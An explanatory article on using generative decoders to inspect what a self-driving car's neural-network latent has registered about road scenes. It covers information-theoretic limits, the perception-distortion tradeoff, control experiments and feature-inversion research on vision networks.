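# Generated pictures as a check on what a self-driving car's model has learned about road scenes

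## How a driving model turns camera images into an internal picture

A self-driving car needs an internal representation of the road before it can choose where to steer. In many recent cars, a neural network turns camera images into this representation, a long list of numbers that people cannot read. In a generative check, engineers train a second, generative network to turn those numbers back into a picture, then compare the picture with the real road. If a pedestrian stands at the kerb and the picture shows an empty kerb, the car's network may have failed to register the pedestrian. Car owners are starting to see generated street views too. Nedelea reported in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla's Reality View, which reached early-access users in November 2026, recreates the street around the car in real time.

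How much a picture can reveal depends on which numbers the generative network started from, so the parts of a driving model come first.

### Boxes and latents

A driving model is the neural network, or set of networks, that turns sensor data into a driving plan. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual stages of the classical design, a modular pipeline. A perception module finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts their paths over several seconds, a planning module picks a path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage outputs something an engineer can read, such as a box with a position, a size, a speed and the label "pedestrian". After a mistake, engineers can check these outputs to find the stage that went wrong.

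The boxes leave out some information, though. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that later stages can never recover it. Their example is an obscured car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. The reflected light shows that a car is there, but a planner that receives only a list of object positions doesn't receive this information.

In an end-to-end model, engineers train the whole path from sensors to driving commands as one task, most often by having the network imitate recorded human drivers. Training determines what the middle of the network contains. Tampuu and colleagues note that having few readable intermediate outputs makes it hard to find out why the model misbehaved.

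Many current systems are somewhere in between. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many systems described that way keep structured intermediate stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system for the company's robotaxis, whose parts exchange both learned lists of numbers and readable objects and road elements. The advantage of readable output, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, is that engineers who know what objects are in a scene can check that the perception module's output includes them all. Checking a model with generated pictures is most useful where no such output exists, or where the car does not use it to drive.

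### The pedestrian behind the van

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h along a residential street, and a pedestrian is waiting to cross at the front end of a white van parked on the right. The van hides all but the pedestrian's head, one shoulder and part of a leg from the car's front camera. Engineers regard scenes like this as hard. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that milliseconds matter when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

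The driving model's encoder turns camera images into the latent, the list of numbers that stands for the scene inside the model. In 2021, comma.ai, a company that makes a driver-assistance device, had a vision model that turned two camera frames into 1,024 numbers, according to *an architecture for life* (2021) by the company's founder, geohot. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) limited a later comma.ai encoder by adding random noise to its output during training, until the output could carry only about 700 bits. That is under 90 bytes, roughly one line of plain text. (A number in a noisy list can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, so a number no stronger than its noise carries at most half a bit.) They wanted to stop the car from learning to exploit flaws in simulated images. But with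 so little room, the encoder cannot keep details such as dents in a van or the weave of a pedestrian's coat. It keeps what helps the model produce the outputs that training rewards, which may or may not include a pedestrian who is only half visible.

The policy turns the latent into steering, speed or a planned path. In Goff and colleagues' system, it is a small network that takes the encoder's output from the last two seconds and produces a desired curvature and acceleration. In the van scene, a good policy would slow down and move a little to the left.

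The policy does not need a box or the word "pedestrian" at any point between the camera and the steering. If the car does not slow down for a pedestrian, the encoder may have dropped the pedestrian, or the latent may contain the pedestrian and the policy may give that no weight. The two faults need different repairs, but a person cannot tell them apart by looking at the raw numbers. The display in the car does not show which fault occurred either. The comma.ai network also outputs lane lines and road edges, but Goff and colleagues use these only for visualization, and the steering policy never receives them.

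### Turning a latent back into a picture

A decoder turns a latent into an image, a video or an overhead map. To train one for an existing driving model, engineers can run a large amount of road footage through the model's encoder, leaving the encoder unchanged, and save each latent with the image it came from. The decoder generates an image from each latent, and the training procedure adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the difference between that image and the saved one. After enough training, the decoder can draw streets that were not in its training footage. It can show the van, and also the pedestrian if the latent contains enough information about them. Because the decoder also learns what streets usually look like, part of any picture is fill-in, detail that comes from the decoder's training and not from the latent.

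Overhead maps require less invented detail. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes occupancy grids, in which each cell of space has a probability of being occupied. The pedestrian would appear as a few filled cells next to the van's block of cells, with no coat or face.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a small latent, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that latent. Engineers train the two together. *openpilot 0.11*, a release note for comma.ai's driving software, describes an autoencoder that compresses two camera views from 196,608 numbers to 16,384. Its training score combines squared error with a measure of perceptual similarity and an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real frames.

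Converting camera images into an internal picture loses some kinds of information more than others. Goff and colleagues measured this loss for an earlier autoencoder, using a separate network that estimates the car's motion from video. The network's estimate of forward speed was off by an average of 0.46 metres per second on original footage and 0.59 on footage that had gone through the autoencoder. The error in the position of lane lines rose only slightly, from 15.9 to 16.0 centimetres.

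A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise in steps. In the version that comma.ai uses, engineers blend a real (compressed) image x with random noise ε during training:

x_τ = τε + (1 − τ)x

Here τ runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, pure noise. The network learns to estimate x − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and takes 15 short steps, estimating the direction again before each one. Extra inputs, such as earlier frames or a latent, steer the result. Because the starting noise differs from run to run, the same inputs can yield different pictures. If the latent encodes a pedestrian but not the colour of their coat, the coat may be red in one run and grey in the next.

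A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often given the car's planned actions. It is defined by this task and can be built from different kinds of network, including autoencoders and diffusion models. The comma.ai simulator described in *openpilot 0.11* uses both. An autoencoder compresses camera frames into latents, a diffusion model generates the next latent from two seconds of past footage and the car's motion, and the decoder turns the result into video. Repeating this frame by frame gives a rollout, a sequence of future scenes. The diffusion model also receives one second of footage from the end of the stretch, so its rollouts are guided towards a known outcome rather than predicted from the past alone. Other world models produce no images. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) describes a family of these that predict the next latent directly, which avoids the computation needed to generate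 pixels.

A generated picture may come from a different latent than the one the car uses to drive. comma.ai uses its world model to train the driving policy, but the car itself drives with smaller networks. Waymo (2026) likewise presents its Waymo World Model as a tool for simulation. Because a simulator of this kind has its own latent, it could draw a pedestrian perfectly even if the car's encoder failed to represent them.

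### Where in the driving model the picture comes from

Even with the right network, a decoder can generate a picture from the encoder's output for the current frame, from a memory the model builds over several frames, or from a predicted future.

The encoder's output covers one instant. If a cyclist rides past and blocks the camera's view of the pedestrian for half a second, a correct picture from that instant shows a cyclist and a van but no pedestrian.

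A memory can bridge the gap. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from the fact that a car never has access to the complete state of its surroundings, such as stretches of road that something blocks from view or the intentions of other drivers. A latent state that the model carries along from frame to frame has to stand in for it. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) writes the update as

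ŝₜ ~ p(ŝₜ | ŝₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

so the new state ŝₜ depends on the previous state, the previous action a and the new camera observation o. A pedestrian who registered before the cyclist came past can persist in ŝₜ. The policy in *openpilot 0.11* has a plainer memory, two seconds of context at five frames a second. If a picture from memory lacks the pedestrian, that is a much worse sign than an empty picture from the one blocked frame.

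To predict a future state, the model computes ŝₜ₊₁ from ŝₜ and a planned action, with no new camera image. Engineers can decode these states into pictures too. *DreamerAD* (2026) mentions accident analysis as a use for such frames, though its training skips the decoding to save computation. Predicted pictures are harder to judge as right or wrong. If the picture for two seconds ahead shows an empty road, the model's memory may have lost the pedestrian, or it may still hold the pedestrian and the model predicts that they will wait, which could be a sensible forecast.

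### Five kinds of misperception

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, formally define a misperception as any output y that differs from T(x), the correct result of a perception task for the camera image x. This works for bounding boxes, but a latent has no labels and so no correct value to compare it with. For a latent, a misperception has to be defined more loosely, as a mismatch between the latent and the road. People can notice that mismatch only after something, such as a decoder, translates the latent.

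*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists four main kinds of error: missed objects, invented objects, wrong classes and wrong parameters. Splitting the parameters into place and motion gives five, all of which can occur at the van. The model misses the pedestrian if the latent contains only the van and a clear road. It invents one if nobody is there and it mistakes the van's wing mirror for a head. It misplaces the pedestrian if the latent puts them on the pavement when they already have a foot on the road. It misclassifies them if it puts a post in the right spot instead of a head and shoulder. It gets their motion wrong if it represents them as standing still after they have started walking.

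These kinds of error overlap. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) observes that a large position error can count as both a miss and an invention, since the pedestrian is absent from one place and present in another. Errors also come and go. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) includes a scenario in which the detection of a crossing pedestrian flickers, and a single still picture would catch that only by luck.

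Different kinds of perception error have different consequences. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) sorts errors by whether they make a scene look safer or more dangerous than it is. Missing a pedestrian or placing them too far away makes the street look safer, while inventing one leads to needless braking. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures these consequences using recorded drives. One phantom object persisted ahead of the car for 19 seconds and, by the paper's measure, would have reduced the car's speed by 7.2 metres per second. A real vehicle in the car's own lane went undetected for about 16 seconds and required braking that peaked at 2.4 metres per second squared. Across two datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors were too minor to matter by the paper's thresholds. If latents err in similar proportions,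 most of the differences that a generative check finds will be harmless, and somebody will have to pick out the few that are not.

### What registers now and what the model has learned

A latent changes with every frame, while the network's weights, which hold what it learned in training, stay fixed as the car drives. Whether the latent contains a particular pedestrian at a given moment is therefore a separate question from whether the model has learned that people step out from behind parked vans. *Latent-WAM* (2026), for example, uses a world model only during training, to teach the encoder how scenes develop, and discards it before the car drives. Whatever the encoder learned about hidden pedestrians remains in its weights, but there is no longer a rollout to inspect.

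A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 shows why the separation matters. According to a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a 9-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. A driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and struck the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A picture decoded from the latent a few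 seconds before the crash could have been accurate in every detail, with no child in it, and still not have shown whether the car was being cautious enough.

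## What a generated picture can prove and what it cannot

A decoded picture of the street that shows no pedestrian beside the van does not prove that the encoder missed one, because decoders can leave out things that are in the latent and add things that are not. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use diffusion models to turn brain scans into pictures of what a person was looking at. They have found that these models can produce convincing pictures even from scrambled brain data.

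### The chain from street to picture

Call the street scene S, the camera image X, the latent Z and the generated picture G. In the simplest set-up, each depends on the scene only through the one before it:

S → X → Z → G

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, on average. It is zero when the two are unrelated. For any chain of this kind the data-processing inequality holds:

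I(S; G) ≤ I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that Z and G together carry about the scene:

I(S; Z) + I(S; G | Z) = I(S; G) + I(S; Z | G)

A term with a bar counts only information that is new to someone who already has the item after the bar. Anyone who has Z learns nothing more about the scene from G, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(S; G) is no larger than I(S; Z).

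*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies this to generated images in science and concludes that processing a recording cannot add information about the thing recorded. In the van scene, suppose the encoder produced exactly the same latent whether or not the pedestrian was there. Any decoder working from that latent, however large, would then draw a pedestrian equally often in both cases.

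The inequality limits averages over many scenes, so a single picture can still be right by luck. It can also easily contain more detail than the latent. A latent of about 700 bits, like comma.ai's, cannot specify every pixel of a street view, so the decoder has to supply the rest. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that a vision network's features underdetermine the image, and that restoring it means generating plausible details. A diffusion decoder gets some of those details from the random noise it starts with. That noise is independent of the street, so the inequality still holds.

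Other inputs can break it. Engineers may give a decoder something extra, W, to make its pictures sharper or steadier. The limit then becomes

I(S; G) ≤ I(S; W) + I(S; Z | W)

and the first term on the right has nothing to do with the latent. If W is the raw camera image, the picture can be perfect while the latent is blank. A map does less damage. It contains kerbs, lanes and crossings but no pedestrians, so a drawn pedestrian still counts as evidence about the latent, while a drawn zebra crossing may not.

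The picture is harder to interpret when the decoder also takes its own previous frames as input. If it generated those frames from earlier latents, the picture can contain information from any latent in the sequence, so a pedestrian may stay on screen after the current latent has lost them. Mistakes can persist in the same way. In *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, Chen and Khisti (2026) describe a choice in video compression between matching real footage one frame at a time and matching whole sequences. Matching sequences gives steadier video but carries errors into later frames, which they call error permanence. If the sequence starts from real footage, as in comma.ai's simulator, the decoder also receives raw pixels.

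The decoder's weights can also supply details that are missing from the latent. If the test street was in the training footage, a latent that identifies only the location might be enough for the decoder to draw the van that was parked there on the day of filming. Kamitani and Shirakawa class this as leakage. Testing the decoder on roads and days that were not in its training data avoids the problem.

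### Four inferences from the picture

A generated picture that shows the pedestrian doesn't prove that the latent contains one, because the decoder may have filled it in. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of people looking at photographs and shuffled the values at each point of the brain separately, which destroyed any link between a scan and its photograph. They then fed the shuffled data into a published reconstruction method, generated five images per photograph and kept the best match, as the original study had done. The results still looked convincing. In another test, where people had looked at simple geometric shapes, two such methods produced realistic images that were nothing like the shapes. Streets are probably more repetitive than a collection of photographs, which would let a decoder fill in even more without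 the latent.

How strong the evidence is depends on a ratio:

P(shown | registered) / P(shown | not registered)

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the rate at which spurious reconstructions pass a test matters more than the rate at which genuine ones do, because a good system's genuine reconstructions nearly always pass. In their example, genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06, so looking realistic is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, the ratio is 90.

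A person somewhere in the picture is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the person is at the front end of the van with one shoulder and part of a leg showing, because a decoder filling in plausible details would seldom get all of that right. These details are not fully independent, though. A decoder that draws someone waiting at a kerb will also give them a plausible posture and clothing, so those matches shouldn't be counted separately.

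If a generated picture leaves out a pedestrian who was in the real scene, the encoder may have missed them, or the decoder may be too weak to draw what the latent contains. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) warns that a decoder trained on a limited dataset may generalise poorly to kinds of latent that were rare in that dataset. If the visible parts of the pedestrian fill only a thousandth of the frame, leaving them out also adds very little to the average error over pixels, so training does little to correct the omission.

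Suppose each of 1,000 scenes contains a pedestrian, and the encoder registers the pedestrian in 950 of them. The decoder draws the pedestrian in 98% of the scenes where the encoder registered one and in 10% of the scenes where it did not. It omits 19 of the 950 registered pedestrians and 45 of the 50 missed ones. If a picture shows no pedestrian, the chance that the encoder missed one is therefore 45 in 64, or about 70%.

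For a rare kind of object, perhaps a person on crutches, the decoder might draw only 60% of those that the encoder registered, omitting 380 of them. The same 45 real misses are now among 425 pictures that lack the object, so the chance that an omission reflects a real miss falls to about 11%. The last row below adds a parked van on a street where vans are always parked. The decoder draws the van 98% of the time when the encoder has registered it, and still 90% of the time when it has not.

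| Invented case (encoder registers 95%) | Drawn when registered | Drawn when not registered | If absent from the picture, chance the encoder missed it | If present in the picture, chance the encoder registered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 98% | 10% | 70% | 99.5% |
| Rare object, weak decoder | 60% | 10% | 11% | 99.1% |
| Parked van, heavy fill-in | 98% | 90% | 21% | 95.4% |

Seeing the van in the picture barely changes the estimate from its starting point of 95%. The starting point also matters. If the encoder missed half of all people on crutches instead of 5%, an absence would mean a 69% chance of a miss, even with the weak decoder. That higher rate may be more realistic, since an object that was rare in the decoder's training footage was quite possibly rare in the encoder's too. But an engineer who doesn't know either rate can't conclude much from the absence alone.

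The third inference is from a wrong picture to a misperception by the model. Suppose the picture shows a post where a pedestrian is standing. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot in the picture alone, from plausible details that are false for that particular scene. The post is a plausible detail, so only a comparison with the real street exposes it. That comparison does not show whether the error was in the latent or introduced by the decoder. The latent may contain a post, or only something thin and upright that the decoder turned into a post because posts are common. Or the latent may represent the pedestrian correctly, and the decoder may have drawn it wrong.

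Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an image is recovered from an incomplete measurement, a false detail can transfer from one scene to another only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurement. In a driving model, the latent takes the place of the measurement. If a pedestrian and a post produce nearly the same latent, a decoder that always draws the pedestrian correctly must sometimes draw a pedestrian where there is a post. In this case the wrong picture does show that the encoder hardly separates the two. That need not be dangerous, since a policy that slows down for anything upright at the kerb would not have to tell them apart.

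The last inference, from "shown" to "used in driving", is the weakest. The decoder and the policy both take the latent as input but process it separately, and the decoder's training does not depend on what the policy does. comma.ai's lane lines, for example, are correct but play no part in the driving, because they appear on a display and never reach the steering policy.

Even a policy that receives the whole latent may be unable to detect the pedestrian in it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to the computing power of whoever extracts it. An encrypted message contains everything the sender wrote but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Processing can make existing information easier to use without creating any, so this definition does not contradict the data-processing inequality, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains.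 A large diffusion decoder might therefore recover a pedestrian from faint traces in the latent that a small policy network cannot use. To find out whether the pedestrian affects the driving, engineers have to change the pedestrian, in the scene or in the latent, and see whether the car's plan changes.

### Why a more lifelike picture can be a less exact record

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of brain decoding, that human raters reward natural-looking pictures. This gives engineers a reason to train decoders that produce them. Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that, past a certain point, making pictures more realistic makes them less accurate.

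They keep two measures apart. Distortion is the average difference between the generated image and the original, E[Δ(X, G)]. Perceptual quality ignores the original. It depends on how closely generated images as a group resemble real images as a group, measured as a distance d(p_X, p_G) between two probability distributions. When that distance is zero, the best possible judge can do no better than toss a coin when asked which images are real. A machine that ignored its input and put out random real photographs would have perfect perceptual quality. The tradeoff is the curve

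P(D) = min d(p_X, p_G), subject to E[Δ(X, G)] ≤ D

This curve gives the smallest distance from realism that any method can reach if its distortion is at most D. Blau and Michaeli prove that, for any measure of distortion, the curve never rises as D grows and is convex. For a method on the sloping part of the curve, more realism means more distortion, and a given gain in realism adds the most distortion when the method's pictures are already very lifelike.

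For squared error, they also prove a limit on the price. If D_min is the smallest error that any method can achieve, and D_max the smallest error achievable with perfect realism, then

D_max ≤ 2 D_min

or 3 decibels in the units that image engineers use. One way to get perfect realism is to draw a random image from all those that could have produced the latent, each with its proper probability, and this method has an error of exactly 2 D_min.

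A made-up example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose that, given the latent, there is a 30% chance that the pedestrian is there. If a pedestrian counts as 1 and an empty kerb as 0, a decoder trained to minimise squared error draws the average, 0.3, which would look like a pale smear. Its expected error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A decoder that draws at random produces realistic streets, with a sharp pedestrian 30% of the time and a clean kerb 70% of the time. Its squared error is 1 whenever the picture doesn't match the real street, which happens with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so its expected error is twice as large.

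A decoder could also draw the single most likely picture every time. Here that picture is the empty kerb, and the error is 0.30. Blau and Michaeli tried the equivalent on noisy images of handwritten digits, in a collection where about one image in eleven was blank. As they added noise, more and more of the output images were blank. A driving model's decoder that works this way would tend to erase pedestrians whose presence is uncertain, and its tidy pictures would not show that uncertainty.

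Blau and Michaeli also found this increase in error in practice. Among the 16 algorithms they compared for enlarging photographs fourfold, the most lifelike had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate, or nearly twice the squared error. The increase can be smaller than the twofold limit, as in a simple example they give. Chen and Khisti describe a case in which the squared error exactly doubles, where the decoder must match the statistics of whole sequences and shares no random numbers with the encoder. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result for uncertainty, which they measure by how widely the errors are spread. In their analysis, perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

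None of this proves that lifelike pictures get pedestrians wrong. Squared error is measured across all pixels, so the extra error could all be in the leaves and brickwork. Blau and Michaeli also found the tradeoff milder for measures that capture what an image contains. But realism is not evidence of accuracy, and a pale smear at the kerb represents a 30% chance of a pedestrian better than a sharp picture with or without one.

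*Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) shows that high realism in compression requires either lower accuracy or a higher bit rate. A generative check leaves the encoder as it is, so the bit rate can't rise and greater realism has to reduce accuracy. Chen and Khisti report that one encoder can serve both accurate and lifelike decoders, exactly in a simple mathematical case and approximately in general. An engineer could train two decoders on the same latents and compare the blurred, accurate picture with the sharp, lifelike one.

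### Controls

The percentages above were invented, but engineers can estimate real ones by withholding the latent and looking at what the decoder draws without it. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a diffusion decoder that receives nothing from the encoder becomes an unconditional image generator. Mayo, Wang and colleagues built a baseline of this kind for brain decoding in *BrainBits* (2024) by training reconstruction methods on random numbers instead of brain scans. Both image methods they tested still scored high.

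They also passed the real scans through a narrow bottleneck. For one method, replacing about 14,000 numbers with 50 still gave 95% of the full score on one measure of similarity and 75% on another. A score for the whole picture can evidently stay high while most of the signal goes unused, so a check on pedestrians is safer if it scores the pedestrian rather than the whole picture.

The no-latent baseline averages over all kinds of street, so it would not show whether a decoder adds pedestrians more often beside a parked van than on a motorway. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend a negative control that matches the real case in everything except the target. Here that means filming the same street and van with nobody there, then counting how often a pedestrian appears in the generated pictures. If that happens often, either the encoder or the decoder is adding people who aren't there, and a pedestrian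 in a picture is weaker evidence that the model detected a real one.

Swapped latents test whether a picture depends on its own scene. The engineer scores each picture against the real street, repeats the procedure with a latent from another scene, and takes the difference:

Λ = average score with the right latent − average score with a swapped latent

Zhang and colleagues propose this quantity for brain decoding, with the random seeds held fixed, and describe it as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated on independent data. The result depends heavily on which latent is swapped in. A latent from a motorway scene will lower the score even if the original latent contains only the type of road. Swapping in the latent of a similar residential street, with a van and no pedestrian, is a much harder test.

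They give a formula that shows how flattering easy comparisons can be. Suppose the test asks which of two candidate scenes a picture matches, the scenes fall into k equally common types, and the picture reveals the type perfectly and nothing else. The expected accuracy is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

With ten types of street, that is 95%, from pictures that contain no information about pedestrians at all.

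Drawing many random samples from one latent helps show which aspects of a picture the latent determines. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) used this method on image-recognition networks in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. Aspects that stay the same across samples are probably in the latent, and aspects that vary are not. But a decoder with a strong learned bias can fill in the same detail every time even when the latent doesn't contain it, and Iagaru and colleagues warn that low variation across samples can make a hallucination look like a confident result.

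Drawing several samples can also make the weak decoder from the earlier example more informative. If it omits registered objects at random, 40% of the time and independently in each sample, then an object absent from all five samples drawn has a 75% chance of being a real miss, up from 11% for one sample. If it omits the object because it never learned to draw crutches, more samples won't help. The engineer must also consider all the samples rather than select one, because with a fill-in rate of 10% and independent samples, at least one picture in five will contain a pedestrian 41% of the time, even though the latent contains none.

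Another useful baseline is an untrained encoder with random weights, which Bordes and colleagues included alongside their trained networks. Random weights don't erase an image, so a capable decoder may recover a fair amount from the latent. If it recovers the pedestrian equally well from the trained and untrained encoders, the picture may accurately show what the latent contains, but it isn't evidence that training taught the model anything about pedestrians.

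When a picture is wrong, the engineer can feed it back into the encoder. If the generated post leads to almost the same latent as the real pedestrian, the encoder barely distinguishes them, however good or bad the decoder is. If the latent is quite different, the decoder is more likely at fault. Bordes and colleagues used this kind of check to confirm that their samples matched the representations they came from. A half-hidden pedestrian may shift the latent only slightly in any case, so the engineer has to judge carefully what counts as "almost the same". A good match also doesn't show that the picture resembles the road. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe brain-decoding images that scored about 75% on a two-way test in the same feature space that had produced them, but near chance when compared by pixels.

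The remaining possibility is that the decoder is weak. In brain decoding, researchers can test this by bypassing the brain, feeding the generator the true latent of a known image and seeing whether the image comes back. Mayo and colleagues found that even with perfect latents, the two image methods reached surprisingly low scores. A driving model has no known correct latent to test with, because its own latent is what is being checked. The nearest equivalent is a set of scenes in which other evidence shows that the latent contains the object, for example because the car reliably stops for it and drives on when it is removed. The share of those scenes in which the decoder draws the object is an estimate of the 98% or the 60%. There may be too few such scenes to make this estimate for people on crutches stepping out from behind vans.

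## Rebuilding images from frozen vision networks

Much of the evidence on how well pictures can show what a vision system has encoded comes from networks that classify photographs or find objects in them. Researchers freeze a trained network so that its weights no longer change, then rebuild images from the numbers inside it, which are called features. This process is called feature inversion. The features that a network passes to its later stages play the same role as the latent in a driving model.

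### False alarms in an object detector

One early experiment concerned a detector that reported a car in a patch of sea water. The detector worked from HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients), which record how strongly brightness changes, and in which directions, in each small cell of an image. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) introduced a way of turning these features back into pictures, known as HOGgles. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, extended it. The method needs two dictionaries of small building blocks, U for images and V for features. The researchers learn both together from millions of image patches, so that the same weights α describe a patch x and its features φ:

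x ≈ Uα and φ ≈ Vα

To invert a set of features φ, the program looks for a few blocks in V whose weighted sum is φ, then adds up the matching blocks in U with the same weights.

The picture rebuilt from the sea-water patch looked like a car. Pictures rebuilt from other high-scoring false alarms also looked like the reported objects, although the original photographs did not. The chair detector had responded to buses, and the person detector to cherries. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the HOG features caused these errors, so more training data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them.

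The dictionaries might have added the car-like shapes themselves, though, since they do add other details. HOG does not explicitly encode colour, yet a version trained on colour photographs often coloured grass and sky correctly.

An experiment with people supports the conclusion. For each category, online participants looked at pictures made from about 5,000 of the detector's top-scoring patches, a fifth of which contained the real object. Twenty-five people judged each picture, and they ranked cars about as well as the detector did, chairs slightly better and people slightly worse. When they saw the original photographs instead, they recognised chairs almost perfectly, which means that much of the information separating real chairs from false ones was lost between the photograph and the picture. HOG probably caused most of that loss, but the inversion lost some detail too, since a much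 slower program, which drew random triangles and kept those that improved the match, recovered finer detail after a few days.

Vondrick and colleagues also asked people to sort pictures of 2,000 patches into 20 categories. People sorted 38% correctly, compared with 19% when they saw the line diagrams that researchers normally used to display HOG features, and 5% for guessing. A rival method, which averaged photographs of similar patches, matched the original pixels slightly better, but people sorted only 28% of its pictures correctly.

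### Two ways to invert a neural network

Neural networks learn their own features, so researchers needed methods that would work on any layer. They first tested the two classic methods on AlexNet, an image classifier. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, followed by three fully connected layers, which combine information from the whole image. The last layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each category.

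Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for an image whose features match. The program starts from random noise, runs it through the frozen network and compares the features at a chosen layer with the target features Φ₀. It then works backwards through the network to find how each pixel should change to reduce the mismatch, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats this many hundreds of times. The quantity it minimises is

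‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x) stands for the features of the current image x, and R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The penalty matters a great deal. With a much smaller λ, the features still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a decoder instead, on pairs of photographs and features. Because they minimise squared error, the ideal decoder produces

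f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

the average of all natural images that could have produced those features, weighted by how likely each one is. Anything that the features leave open comes out blurred, so the amount of blur indicates how much the network has discarded. Training takes a long time, but each picture then takes about 5 milliseconds, against 6 seconds for the search.

### What survives at each depth

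Both methods recovered recognisable photographs from AlexNet's convolutional layers, with less fine detail at greater depth. The reconstructions became much worse at the first fully connected layer, where Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstruction error roughly doubled. Beyond that point, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produced sharp fragments, turning one flamingo into several flamingo parts at different positions and sizes. The trained decoder instead produced a blurred image with the right colours and with large objects in roughly the right places, even from the network's final 1,000 numbers.

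To test whether the decoder was just filling in colours from its training data, Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple to make it green or blue. The reconstructions changed to match, so the features still contained the colour that the search had failed to recover. The search probably lost it because colour affects the deepest features only slightly. An image with the wrong colours can have features close enough to the original's for the search to stop there, while a decoder can learn from thousands of examples to detect the small difference.

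Most of the information in the final layer was in the low scores for categories the network had not chosen. Setting the five highest scores to zero hardly changed the reconstruction. A later stage that received only the winning category would have received almost none of this information.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's results also show that matching features is a poor test of how well a picture reproduces the original photograph. The average mismatch was lowest at the last layer, at 8.5%, yet the pictures rebuilt from that layer had lost most of their detail. The features there retained so little of the photograph that many different images could match them.

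To estimate how much of the information loss came from training AlexNet to classify, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the whole system, including AlexNet's previously frozen weights, to reconstruct images. The reconstructions from deep layers improved greatly. A network of that shape could therefore have kept much more of the image, but training for classification did not require this.

Object detectors are closer to what a self-driving car needs. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) inverted DETR, a detector that outputs boxes and labels. They trained a separate inverse network for each stage and chained them, so rebuilding an image from the last stage uses all of them. The mean squared error of the rebuilt images rose from 0.019 after the first stage to 0.046 after the second, 0.094 after the stage that picks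 out objects, and 0.101 at the boxes and labels. A Vision Transformer, which classifies whole images, kept far more detail throughout.

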